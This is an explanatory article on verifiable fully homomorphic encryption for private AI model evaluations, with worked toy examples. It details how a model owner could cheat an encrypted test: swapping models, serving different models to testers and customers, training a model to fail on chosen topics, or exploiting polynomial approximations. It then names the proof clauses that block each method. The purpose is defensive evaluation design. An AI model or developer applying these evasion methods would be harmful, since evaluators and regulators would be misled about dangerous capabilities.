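# Proving that an encrypted model evaluation was run honestly: integrity and verifiable fully homomorphic encryption

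## What homomorphic encryption does in a model evaluation

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. A user encrypts an input and sends the resulting ciphertext to a server. The server runs a program on it and returns the output as another ciphertext, which the user decrypts with a secret key that only they hold. Cryptographers posed the problem of building such a scheme in 1978, and Craig Gentry described the first plausible one in 2009.

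One proposed use of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is testing AI models. An evaluator has secret test items, and a model's owner has secret weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's behavior. The evaluator encrypts the items, the owner runs the model on the ciphertexts, and the evaluator decrypts and scores the answers. The weights stay on the owner's machines, and the items never appear there in readable form. But the encryption gives the evaluator no evidence that the owner ran the agreed model, or any model. Verifiable FHE adds a check that the returned ciphertext came from the agreed computation.

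### Why neither side will show its data

A test item is much less useful once a model has trained on it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by querying them, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in all. Some items are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of cyberattacks. The model's owner, meanwhile, has spent heavily on the weights and fears losing them to competitors or thieves.

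Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because each party needs something that the other wants to keep private. They find that current practice mainly protects the owner. Evaluators usually send their questions through an interface that the owner runs, and have to trust that nobody logs them. To avoid that risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one. Giving evaluators the weights would solve their problem, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

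States have a similar problem with higher stakes. A government may hesitate to restrain its own AI developers if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. One rule they consider would require tests of how much a new model eases access to weapons of mass destruction before it is widely deployed. Neither government would want to give the other its best model, and a detailed test for weapons knowledge is itself sensitive. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise states to develop their own evaluations and keep at least some of the content secret.

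FHE is one of several ways to run such a test. Trask and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted. They describe this as the first double-blind test of a proprietary frontier-class model. With an enclave, both parties have to trust the hardware. Secure multiparty computation relies on cryptography instead. The two sides' machines compute jointly by exchanging masked messages, which means sending far more data. When Rajore and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,153 items this way, the machines exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes when both parties sent their data to a single trusted machine.

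With FHE, the evaluator can send ciphertexts, wait, and receive ciphertexts back without having to trust special hardware, but the method requires a lot of computation. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, judge existing systems for running language models this way to be "far from practical deployment". An encrypted evaluation of a frontier model is therefore still a design to prepare for, though evaluators can try it on small models.

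### Hiding a message behind a small error

Modern FHE schemes are based on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Suppose s is a secret list of numbers. Someone picks a random list a of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a·s, and publishes a together with a·s. Each pair is a linear equation in the unknown s, and a computer with enough of them can find s quickly by Gaussian elimination, which combines equations until one unknown is left.

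If a small random error is added to each published value, elimination combines the errors along with the equations, and they soon obscure the answer. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024, a revised version of the original work) shows this for the simplest case, where all numbers are 0 or 1. There, elimination yields a guess at one bit of the secret that is better than chance by only an exponentially small margin. For larger numbers, Regev proved that an efficient method for solving LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Nobody knows such an algorithm, which is good evidence that LWE is hard, but its hardness, on which the secrecy of the test items depends, remains a conjecture.

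To encrypt a message m, the evaluator computes a·s from a fresh random a and the secret s, then adds a small error (the noise) and m multiplied by a factor large enough that the noise doesn't obscure it. The ciphertext consists of a and this sum. To decrypt, the evaluator subtracts a·s, which only the holder of s can do, and rounds away the noise. In the typical sizes given in Kun's (2024) overview of the field, a 4-bit message sits at the top of a 32-bit number and the secret has about 800 bits.

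### A model small enough to check by hand

In a small example, a model scores an item x = (x₁, x₂) as w·x + 1, with secret weights w = (2, 5). The evaluator knows this formula but not w. The secret test item is x = (3, 4), so the correct score is 2·3 + 5·4 + 1 = 27.

For the encryption, let the secret be the single number s = 7, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 4096, as a clock's does at 12. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

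b = a·s + e + 64m (mod 4096),

where e is the noise. The factor 64 leaves room for messages from 0 to 63. The evaluator encrypts the two halves of the item:

- for m = 3, with a = 100 and e = 1: b = 700 + 1 + 192 = 893
- for m = 4, with a = 50 and e = −2: b = 350 − 2 + 256 = 604

The owner receives (100, 893) and (50, 604), multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 5, and adds them. To account for the "+ 1" in the formula, the owner adds 64 to the second entry:

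2·(100, 893) + 5·(50, 604) + (0, 64) = (450, 4870) = (450, 774) (mod 4096).

The evaluator gets back (450, 774) and computes 774 − 450·7 = −2376, which wraps around to 1720. Dividing by 64 gives about 26.9, which rounds to 27, the right score. The owner computed it without seeing the 3, the 4 or the 27.

The missing tenth is noise. The owner's arithmetic applied the same operations to the errors as to the messages, turning 1 and −2 into 2·1 + 5·(−2) = −8, which is why the result is 27·64 − 8 = 1720. Rounding can absorb an error of up to about 32 in either direction. If the second ciphertext had carried an error of −7, the total error would have been −33, and the evaluator would have decrypted 26, a plausible score with nothing to show that it was wrong.

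The secret s is a single small number only for illustration, and it protects nothing. It has 4,096 possible values, so an owner who can guess the contents of a few ciphertexts can try them all. Real schemes use the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers or on polynomials.

### Multiplication, and keeping the noise down

The owner in the example multiplied ciphertexts only by numbers the owner knew, which is enough for a linear formula. A language model also has to multiply two values that both depend on the input, for instance when its attention layers compare one word with another. When the input is encrypted, both of those values are ciphertexts.

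Multiplying two ciphertexts causes several kinds of trouble. Decryption starts by computing b − a·s, and the product of two such expressions is

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The result has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it takes s² as well as s. Another multiplication would bring in higher powers of s. Multiplication also squares the scaling factor. With the numbers above, (64·3)·(64·4) is 12·4096, which wraps around to zero, so a scheme of this kind has to divide out the extra 64 before the wrap-around destroys the message. Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them roughly multiplies it. Kun describes a program with 3-bit messages in 32-bit numbers, leaving 29 bits for noise. The noise started at about 12 bits; each multiplication doubled the number of bits and each addition raised it by one. The program could do one multiplication and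 about five additions before the noise reached the message.

Schemes therefore use maintenance operations, which repair the ciphertext without changing the message. Relinearization turns the three-part product back into a two-part ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of s² that the evaluator supplies in advance. Modulus switching shrinks the number at which the arithmetic wraps around (4096 in the example) and scales down the whole ciphertext with it, including the noise. Schemes that use modulus switching start with a very large modulus that provides a fixed number of levels. Each multiplication uses up one level, and the computation has to stop when none are left. Cryptographers call this the leveled mode, and it suits programs whose depth, meaning the longest chain of multiplications from input to output, is known beforehand.

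Longer computations need bootstrapping. The server runs the decryption procedure on a noisy ciphertext under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with the noise reset to a low level, and the server never sees the message or the key. In principle, bootstrapping allows computations of any length, but it is slow. Kun reported in 2024 that a single bootstrap took milliseconds in some schemes and seconds to minutes in others. Bootstrapping also requires the extra assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of the key under itself.

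An owner's server may therefore spend much of its time on steps that are not in the model's description. A check that follows the ciphertexts from step to step has to cover those extra steps too.

### The main schemes

Four schemes dominate, most of them named after their authors' initials. BGV and BFV compute exactly on integers. They use polynomials where LWE uses lists of numbers. One polynomial can hold thousands of messages, so a single operation on a ciphertext acts on all of them at once. The main difference between the two is that BGV puts the message in the lowest digits, while BFV puts it in the highest, as in the example above. Both usually run in leveled mode.

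CKKS packs its messages in a similar way but computes approximately on real numbers. It treats the noise as one more rounding error, like those computers make with decimals. After a multiplication, an operation called rescaling reduces the scaling factor and drops some of the least significant digits. Even encrypting a number and immediately decrypting it changes it slightly. Neural networks tolerate such errors well, which is why CKKS has become the main scheme for machine learning.

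TFHE, which Kun calls CGGI, encrypts bits or very small integers one at a time and bootstraps constantly. Its bootstrapping takes under 10 milliseconds on 2024 processors and can apply a lookup table to the message while it reduces the noise. This makes comparisons and branching logic easier than in the other schemes, but arithmetic on large numbers is slow. Researchers have found ways to convert ciphertexts from one scheme to another partway through a program.

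CKKS is the natural choice for a language model. Lim and colleagues explain that it offers only addition, multiplication and rotation (shifting the packed values along by some number of places). These operations suit matrix multiplication but not softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions. The owner therefore has to replace softmax with a polynomial that stays close to it over the expected range. Such polynomials need long chains of multiplications, which use up levels and force bootstrapping, often the step that takes the most computation. The evaluator is therefore already testing an approximation of the model that the owner offers to customers.

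Current systems assume that the user's computer splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers before encrypting them. The conversion uses a table that is part of the model's weights, so an owner who wanted to keep every weight secret could not give that table to the evaluator.

### Commitments and succinct proofs

Efforts to make an owner's work checkable use two more cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. The owner could publish a commitment to w = (2, 5) before the test and, if a dispute arose, open it by revealing the weights, so that anyone could check them against the string. A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the owner cannot later open it to another value, such as (6, 2). It also has to be hiding, meaning that the evaluator can learn nothing about the weights from the string. Harack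 and colleagues suggest using commitments as fingerprints for models, which would let an inspector recognize a model without seeing its contents.

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that a computation was correct. A prover makes the proof, and a verifier checks it alone, with far less work than repeating the computation. In an encrypted evaluation, the owner would be the prover and the evaluator the verifier. The system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier, and sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Some SNARKs, called zkSNARKs, are also zero-knowledge, which means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. With a zkSNARK, an owner could show that a result follows from the evaluator's input and some secret weights without revealing the weights.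 However, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show which weights were used. For the item (3, 4), the weights (6, 2) also give a score of 27, so the same statement is true of both models. The proof can distinguish them if it refers to a commitment to the weights made in advance.

### The honest-but-curious assumption

Most work on FHE does without such tools because it assumes that the server is honest but curious, or semi-honest. Such a server runs exactly the program it agreed to run, but its operator may try to learn from the data. According to Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, virtually all FHE schemes and applications make this assumption. They accept that it can be reasonable, for instance when a company encrypts data only to satisfy a regulator, or when institutions that trust one another pool their records. But FHE is useful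 because anyone can combine valid ciphertexts into new valid ones, and this also lets a server run a different computation and return a result that decrypts without error.

The owner of a model under test has a stake in the result, whereas a hospital that rents a server to analyze encrypted records can hope that the server's operator has none. A high score on a public benchmark helps sell the product, and a low score on a test for dangerous abilities may decide whether the owner can release the model. Owners already act on such incentives within the rules. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the best one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could go further by swapping one version of the model for another between the test and the release.

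They compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain cars recognized an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. An AI developer, they note, would hardly need such detection, because developers usually know when someone is testing their system and control it throughout. With encryption, the model's owner cannot read the test items and so cannot pick out the awkward ones and treat them differently. But the owner can still swap in a different model for the whole test. Encryption may even make this easier, since the owner can tell that a test has begun when a batch of ciphertexts arrives under the evaluator's key.

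The assumption that the server is honest but curious looks even weaker between rival states. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide its violations, and the assumption excludes such a state by definition. Viand and colleagues point out that an intruder can take over a trustworthy institution's server, so the assumption can fail even when the owner means well. Besides falsifying the score, a dishonest server can send back malformed ciphertexts, use the evaluator's reactions to work out the secret key, and then decrypt the test items.

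## How an owner can cheat, and what must be proved

Suppose the owner of the toy model receives the same two ciphertexts as before, (100, 893) and (50, 604), but runs them with the weights (1, 1) instead of (2, 5):

1·(100, 893) + 1·(50, 604) + (0, 64) = (150, 1561).

The evaluator computes 1561 − 150·7 = 511, divides by 64 and rounds to 8. The agreed model would have scored 27, but 8 is also a plausible score, and this ciphertext decrypts as cleanly as the honest one.

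With numbers this small, the evaluator could still work out the weights. The evaluator chose the 100 and the 50, so the returned 150 means that 100w₁ + 50w₂ = 150, and (1, 1) are the only small weights that fit both this equation and the score. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret therefore masks the result before returning it, for instance by adding a random mix of encryptions of zero, which randomizes the ciphertext without changing the message. The evaluator then can't tell from the ciphertext which weights the owner used, so the masking also hides a substitution by a dishonest owner.

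### What each kind of cheating gains

Trask and colleagues distinguish two things a customer wants from someone else's computer, privacy and veracity. FHE provides only privacy. A provider violates veracity by running a different program, or the right program on different data, and passing off the result as genuine.

The simplest way to cheat is to substitute another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the substitutes that a commercial provider might use: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the advertised model, a fine-tuned variant, or a different model altogether. Such a provider mostly wants to save money, while the owner of a model under test mostly wants a particular score. A weaker model, or the same model fine-tuned to refuse, will score low on a test for dangerous abilities, and a stronger model that is too expensive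 to sell will score high on a test of skill. The owner also has a reason to cut costs, because encrypted computation is so slow. *Practical Integrity Protection for Private Computations* (Knabenhans, 2022) describes a server that bills its client for a deeper network than the one it ran.

An evaluator may not be able to detect the substitute from its answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize models by their writing. In earlier work, classifiers with the same setup distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies of themselves, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their auditor can usually also compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but an evaluator testing secret weights has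 no such copy.

An owner can also pass a check honestly and then change models. An evaluator might first ask questions with known answers, to confirm that the model is as good as the owner claims. Viand and colleagues point out that if the weights are private, the server can then switch to a worse model without the client noticing. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, studies a related trick. In an existing scheme called SVIP, the provider must return a summary of the model's internal state on request, but the request comes only after the provider has answered the user. The provider can therefore serve users from a cheaper model and run the advertised one just for the checks. Every substitute Liu tried this way passed a check modeled on SVIP.

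An owner who wants to do even less work can return the same answer to everything. Viand and colleagues consider the function f(x, w₁, w₂) = ⟨x, w₁⟩ + w₂, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias and a standard building block of neural networks. If the server sets w₁ to zero, the output for every input is w₂, which the server can choose freely. In the toy model, an owner with a secret bias could use the weights (0, 0) and a bias of 8, and every item would score 8. How much the owner gains depends on the scoring. The owner doesn't know the right answers, so giving the same answer throughout a test with four options per question would earn about a quarter of the marks. On a test for dangerous knowledge, though, refusing every question would earn the score the owner wants.

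Malformed inputs can spoil the result even when the owner does all the arithmetic correctly. With weights (20, −10), the formula gives 20·3 − 10·4 + 1 = 21, but the errors in the two ciphertexts, 1 and −2, grow to 20·1 + (−10)·(−2) = 40. Rounding can remove an error of only about 32, so the evaluator decrypts 22. Larger overflows produce an effectively random number, and Viand and colleagues note that the client can't tell it from a correct result unless the application restricts what a result may look like. On a test for dangerous knowledge, random answers would make the model appear to lack that knowledge. If the evaluator does notice and asks for a rerun, that may help the owner recover the secret key.

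Finally, the owner can treat some queries differently from others. On an ordinary interface, a provider can compare incoming text with known benchmarks, send the matches to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. Encryption prevents this comparison, but the owner can still recognize the test queries because they are encrypted, and can use one model for them and another for readable queries.

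An owner can also answer a random share of the queries with a different model, which takes no knowledge of the test items. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes small rates of random substitution as the hard case for an auditor, since most answers are genuine and the provider still saves money. In a test, a modest rate could move a score across a threshold. If the true model would answer 60% of the items correctly and the substitute 20%, using the substitute for 30% of the queries lowers the expected score to 48%.

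### A valid proof for the wrong model

Viand and colleagues explain why a proof of correct computation does not rule out every way an owner can cheat. Earlier work on checking FHE mostly assumed that the client supplies both the data and the program, and uses the server only for its speed. In that setting, the client only needs the program to be run correctly. In a model evaluation, the owner supplies the weights, which largely determine the answer, and the evaluator cannot inspect them.

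They therefore distinguish circuit-level from application-level correctness. A circuit is a program written as a fixed network of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. A result is correct at the circuit level if the agreed circuit produces it from the client's input and some input of the server's. It is correct at the application level if it is what the client wanted to know, which here means the agreed model's answer to the test item. In their example, a server that runs encrypted searches of Wikipedia could delete certain articles, search the rest correctly and prove that it did so, all without learning which article the client wanted. The owner of a model could do much the same by training it to perform badly on one subject. The model's weights are applied to the encrypted item, so its answer can depend on the item's topic even though the owner cannot read it.

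The same gap appears in the formal definition of soundness. If the server has no private inputs, a cheater succeeds by getting the client to accept a ciphertext c_y whose decryption differs from f(x). For a server with private inputs w, Viand and colleagues change the condition. The cheater now succeeds only if the client accepts a c_y for which *no* w exists with

Dec(c_y) = f(x, w).

An accepted result must be one that some weights would give. The weights (1, 1) give the score of 8, so the cheating owner can attach a valid proof to it.

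The toy model shows how little such a proof excludes. If the weights can be any whole numbers from 0 to 7, the possible scores for the item (3, 4) are all the whole numbers from 1 to 50 except 2, 3, 6, 45, 48 and 49. A proof that suitable weights exist rules out those six scores and leaves the other 44. Requiring the owner to know the weights, as the construction by Viand and colleagues does, doesn't help, because the owner also knows the substitute's weights.

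Testing more items would narrow the choice if the owner had to use the same weights for all of them. If the item (3, 4) scores 27 and the item (1, 0) scores 3, only the weights (2, 5) fit both. But the definition covers one query at a time, so an owner could use (2, 5) for one item and (1, 1) for the next. A large model also has far more weights than a test has items, so very different models could give the same answers to the whole test.

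### The statement to prove

The remedy is to fix the weights beforehand and make every proof refer to them. The two parties agree on a public architecture f, which specifies the layers of the model and their sizes but leaves the weights blank, and on a set 𝒲 of allowed weights. Before the test, the owner publishes a commitment C. For each item, the evaluator sends a ciphertext c_x, and the owner returns c_y with a proof of knowing weights W and a random string r such that

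- C = Com(W; r),
- c_y = Eval(f, c_x, W), and
- W ∈ 𝒲.

Com is the commitment function, and r keeps C from revealing W. Eval is the entire homomorphic computation, including the maintenance operations. The evaluator knows f, 𝒲, C, c_x and c_y, but never sees W or r.

The basic construction by Viand and colleagues contains the clauses on Eval and on the allowed set, and they suggest the commitment as a further check. Knabenhans combines all three in a single relation and also requires the client's ciphertexts to be valid. An evaluator who encrypted the items can replace this validity requirement by checking that the c_x in the proof is the one that was sent. Because the evaluator encrypts every item afresh, this check also stops an owner from reusing an old answer with its old proof.

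Without the commitment clause, the owner proves only that some weights exist, and can choose new ones for each item. Even with the clause, an owner who commits after the test has begun can choose a model to suit the test, and one who commits after the validation round can still make the swap that Viand and colleagues warn about.

Without the Eval clause, the owner can commit honestly to (2, 5), ignore the item, encrypt an 8 and send it back. Liu acknowledges this limit in a scheme where the provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity. The commitment fixes the record but doesn't prove the provider computed it from the user's input. The Eval clause must also cover the masking step. Otherwise, an owner could run (1, 1), add an encryption of 19 where an encryption of zero should go, and turn the 8 into a 27.

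Without the range clause, the owner can commit to (20, −10), run the computation as agreed and give a valid proof, and the evaluator will still decrypt 22 instead of 21. The equation c_y = Eval(f, c_x, W) relates ciphertexts, and it guarantees that c_y decrypts to f(x, W) only if the noise and the message both stay within bounds. In the toy model, if the entries of every item lie between 0 and 4 and the errors between −2 and 2, weights from 0 to 7 are safe because the message never exceeds 57 and the noise never exceeds 28. The substitute (1, 1) also lies in the allowed range, so the range clause can't replace the commitment.

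All three clauses must also refer to the same W. If each clause could be proved separately, the owner could commit to (2, 5) and compute with (1, 1).

The range clause is an example of what Viand and colleagues call an input predicate, a yes-or-no condition φ(W) that the server's inputs must satisfy for the client to accept. Soundness then requires that a cheater cannot pass verification with weights that fail the condition. The parties could build such conditions into f, but the owner would then have to evaluate them under encryption. Putting them in the proof is easier because the owner has the weights in readable form. A predicate could forbid w₁ = 0 and so rule out the crudest constant answer. Choosing a predicate takes some care, though, because an owner could get around this one with weights that are tiny but not zero.

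### If the architecture is secret as well

The statement above assumes that the evaluator knows f. Knabenhans defends the usual assumption that the architecture is public, arguing that it reveals little about the model compared with the weights, and that the client needs to know roughly how deep the network is to choose encryption parameters. Rajore and colleagues also treat the architecture as public and the weights as private. Commercial owners may want to keep more than the weights secret. When Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, replacing Google's proprietary code with open-source components was too much work, and the evaluators accepted a setup in which they could not inspect all the code.

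To hide the architecture in an encrypted evaluation, the parties would need a universal circuit, which is a fixed public circuit U that takes a description of another circuit as part of its input and runs it, so that U(x, (f, W)) = f(x, W). The owner would commit to f and W together and prove that U ran correctly. Viand and colleagues expect this to be infeasible in most cases, because the universal circuit adds to the overhead of FHE and the proof. Hiding the architecture also weakens the guarantee. Without a commitment, the owner would prove only that some program with some weights gives the result, which is true of almost any result. Viand and colleagues call such correctness guarantees "essentially meaningless", though a proof that the ciphertext is well formed would still help to protect the evaluator's key. An encrypted test therefore almost requires a public architecture, and an owner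 who refuses to disclose it is asking the evaluator to accept much weaker evidence.

### Committing to the wrong model

Even the full statement leaves one large gap, because an owner who commits to (1, 1) before the test and uses (1, 1) throughout satisfies every clause. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof of this type ties an answer to the committed weights, but does not guarantee that those weights belong to a particular reference model or that the model does as much computation as its declared size suggests.

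Proof systems usually don't establish that the commitment is to the right model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes a correctly computed commitment to that model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) relies on a trusted registrar, who receives the architecture and weights before any request, checks their structure and numeric bounds, and fixes the commitment. This prevents later changes, but the scheme is designed for public models. The owner of a secret model would have to show the registrar the weights that the encryption was meant to protect. These checks also wouldn't reveal that the owner had submitted a version trained to fail the test.

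The table assumes that the owner commits before any validation round and that every proof refers to the same commitment.

| Form of cheating | What the owner gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a weaker or safer model than the committed one | A chosen score, or a cheaper run | Commitment and Eval clauses, with the same W |
| Swapping models after a validation round | A good validation result and a different test result | Commitment and Eval clauses, with the same W |
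| Using different models for different items | A small shift in the score that is hard to detect | Commitment and Eval clauses, with the same W |
| Returning a made-up ciphertext | A fixed answer with no computation | Eval clause |
| Changing the answer during masking | A chosen change to the score | Eval clause, if it covers masking |
| Setting w₁ = 0 and choosing w₂ after committing to other weights | A fixed answer with a valid computation | Commitment and Eval clauses, with the same W |
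| Using oversized weights | Garbled answers, and possibly the evaluator's key | Range clause |
| Committing to the wrong model from the start, including one that gives a constant answer | A chosen score with valid proofs | **No clause**; a predicate can exclude some crude cases |
| Committing to a model trained to fail on certain topics | A low score on just those topics | **No clause** |
| Giving customers a different model from the tested one | A test result that doesn't apply to the product | **No clause** |

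## Committing to the weights and tying them to the deployed model

Before an owner can commit to a model's weights, the two parties have to agree on which numbers the weights are. Training produces fractions, usually in a 16-bit floating-point format, but encryption schemes and most proof systems work with integers, so the owner has to round. The result depends on the rounding rule. Suppose training gave the toy model the weights 0.26 and 0.61. Multiplying by 8 and rounding gives (2, 5), the weights in the earlier examples. Multiplying by 16 and rounding gives (4, 10), and 10 is outside the allowed range of 0 to 7. Both pairs come from the same trained model, but a commitment to one doesn't match the other.

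### From trained weights to a published commitment

The parties can proceed in this order:

1. They agree on a public rounding rule, with a scale for each layer, a number of bits and a way to break ties. The owner applies the rule to the trained weights and gets the integers W. For CKKS, the rule should also spell out how to pack W into polynomials, because that step usually involves floating-point arithmetic and two machines can get slightly different integers.
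2. The owner draws a random string r and computes the commitment C = Com(W; r).
3. The owner signs C, together with a description of everything else that affects the model's answers, and publishes both where nobody can alter them later, such as a public log. Until then, the evaluator encrypts nothing, not even the questions for a validation round.
4. For every answer, the evaluator checks that the proof refers to C and to the ciphertext that the evaluator sent, and otherwise rejects the answer.

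The random string r keeps C from revealing the weights. The toy model has only 64 possible pairs of weights, so without r an evaluator could compute the commitment for each pair and see which one matched. A large model has too many possible weights to try them all, but without r an evaluator could still confirm a guess, such as that the owner's weights are copied from an open model.

Even a short fine-tuning run changes W. The owner then has to publish a new commitment, and the old test result doesn't apply to it.

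### Hashes, trees and polynomials

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a 32-byte string, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string. The owner can use that string as a commitment to the weights, but has to reveal all the weights to open it, which is 200 gigabytes for 400 billion weights of 4 bits each.

A Merkle tree lets the owner open one piece of the weights at a time. The owner cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. To open one piece, the owner reveals it along with the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. With a billion pieces, the owner reveals 30 neighboring 32-byte hashes, or 960 bytes, along with the piece.

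In an encrypted test, the owner doesn't want to reveal the weights, so the proof has to show that the weights in the computation are the ones in C. The simplest way is to repeat the hashing inside the proof, but SHA-256 works on individual bits, and a SNARK needs many arithmetic steps to imitate each bit operation. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) measured the overhead for proofs of ordinary inference with six models. On the two smallest, with 8,000 and 280,000 weights, SHA-256 made the prover 18 to 27 times slower than it was with no commitment. On the larger ones, the prover ran out of memory. Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, slowed the prover by a factor of 3 to 19, but the prover still failed on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 81 million weights, even with 4 terabytes of memory.

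A polynomial commitment avoids the hashing. The owner treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that (2, 5) becomes 2 + 5X, and commits to it. The owner can then prove the polynomial's value at any point without revealing the coefficients. In the Artemis construction, the prover first fixes the weights that the computation uses, and only then learns a random point β. The proof computes the value of those weights' polynomial at β, and the verifier compares it with the value from the public commitment. At β = 10, the committed weights give 2 + 5·10 = 52, while the substitute (1, 1) gives 11. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With 81 million coefficients and about 2²⁵⁴ possible points, a substitute would pass with probability about 1 in 2²²⁷.

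This check added at most 8% to the prover's time with KZG, a commitment scheme based on elliptic curves. The GPT-2 proof took 3,964 seconds without a commitment, so tying it to fixed weights added about five minutes. KZG needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy that number. A scheme called IPA needs no such setup and added at most 14%, but it creates more work for the verifier. For GPT-2, the check increased verification time from 8.5 to 35 seconds with IPA, and from 9 to 11 milliseconds with KZG.

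| Commitment | Size | Opening | Prover's time with the check, compared with no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | Reveals all the weights | 18 to 27 times on the two smallest models; out of memory on the others |
| Poseidon hash | About 32 bytes | Reveals all the weights | 3 to 19 times; out of memory on GPT-2 |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | About 1 kilobyte plus the piece itself, for one piece in a billion | At least as much as its hash function alone, if the proof uses every weight |
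| Polynomial commitment, with Artemis | Tens of bytes | Proves a value at one point and keeps the weights hidden | 1.02 to 1.08 times with KZG; 1.03 to 1.14 times with IPA |

Polynomial commitments can still leak the weights if the owner uses them carelessly. From the value 52, the evaluator learns that w₁ + 10w₂ = 52. A second value, 17 at β = 3, would be enough to work out both weights. Artemis therefore has the owner commit in advance to a random mask as well, and reveals only the masked value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without such protection, intended for models with public weights. If the weights were secret, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. The agreement between owner and evaluator should therefore state how many proofs one commitment can safely support.

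A proof about ciphertexts involves far more arithmetic per weight than the proofs Lycklama and colleagues measured, so the commitment should account for an even smaller share of the computation. However, Artemis requires the commitment and the proof to use the same field, meaning arithmetic modulo the same prime.

### Everything else that affects an answer

The signed description in step 3 has to be fairly long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a commercial service would have to fix besides the weights, including the number formats, the network structure, the tokenizer, the templates that wrap a user's message, any hidden prompts, and the rules for choosing each token and for stopping. All of these are small compared with the weights, so every proof can cover them in full.

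The tokenizer and the table that turns tokens into numbers need special care because the evaluator's computer applies them before encrypting. An owner who supplied another model's table would scramble the questions, and the model would fail a test it could have passed. With a Merkle tree, the owner can open just the part that holds the table, and the evaluator can check it against the root.

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that a deployed model reads before each user's message. An instruction to refuse chemistry questions would lower the model's score without changing its weights. If the encrypted test uses a system prompt, the owner has to commit to its text, and the proof has to show that this text was used.

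The decoding rule is the method for choosing the next token from the model's scores. If the owner returns the encrypted scores, the evaluator can decrypt them and apply the rule. A product that picks tokens at random in proportion to their scores may answer differently each time, so a test that always takes the top token measures only part of the product's behavior.

A service may screen questions and answers with a second model, or send some requests to a cheaper one. An encrypted test of the main model skips this filtering and routing. That may suit a test for dangerous abilities, since a thief who stole the weights wouldn't run the filters either. But if the result is supposed to describe the product, the description must specify which filters run and which requests go to which model. Song proposes that each additional model have its own commitment.

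### How the encrypted model differs from the deployed one

Even when all of this is fixed, the encrypted test measures an approximation of the model, because polynomials have to replace softmax, GELU (a smooth curve applied to individual values), and normalization (which divides values by their typical size).

Softmax relies on the exponential eˣ. Implementations usually subtract the largest score first, so x is zero or negative. One polynomial substitute is (1 + x/8)⁸, which takes three successive squarings. Its error is at most about 0.035 for x between −8 and 0, but it fails badly below −8. At x = −20, the true value is nearly zero, but the substitute gives (−1.5)⁸, or about 25.6. If one word has x = 0 and another has x = −20, the first should get nearly all of the model's attention. With the substitute, the second gets 96% of it.

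The owner can use (1 + x/64)⁶⁴ instead. This reduces the largest error to about 0.004 and extends the usable range to −64, but it takes six squarings, which use more of a ciphertext's levels. Fixed precision adds further small errors throughout.

A dishonest owner can exploit this gap by training the model so that questions on one subject push its internal values out of range. The encrypted version would then answer those questions with nonsense, while the deployed version would answer them well. The weights would still match the commitment and every proof would be valid, because the proof covers the polynomial version f̂, not the original function f.

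For deep networks, error limits proven for all possible inputs are usually too loose to be useful. In the toy model, the weights add up to 7, so an error of ε in both inputs can grow to 7ε in the score. After ten such layers, the error could have grown by a factor of 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

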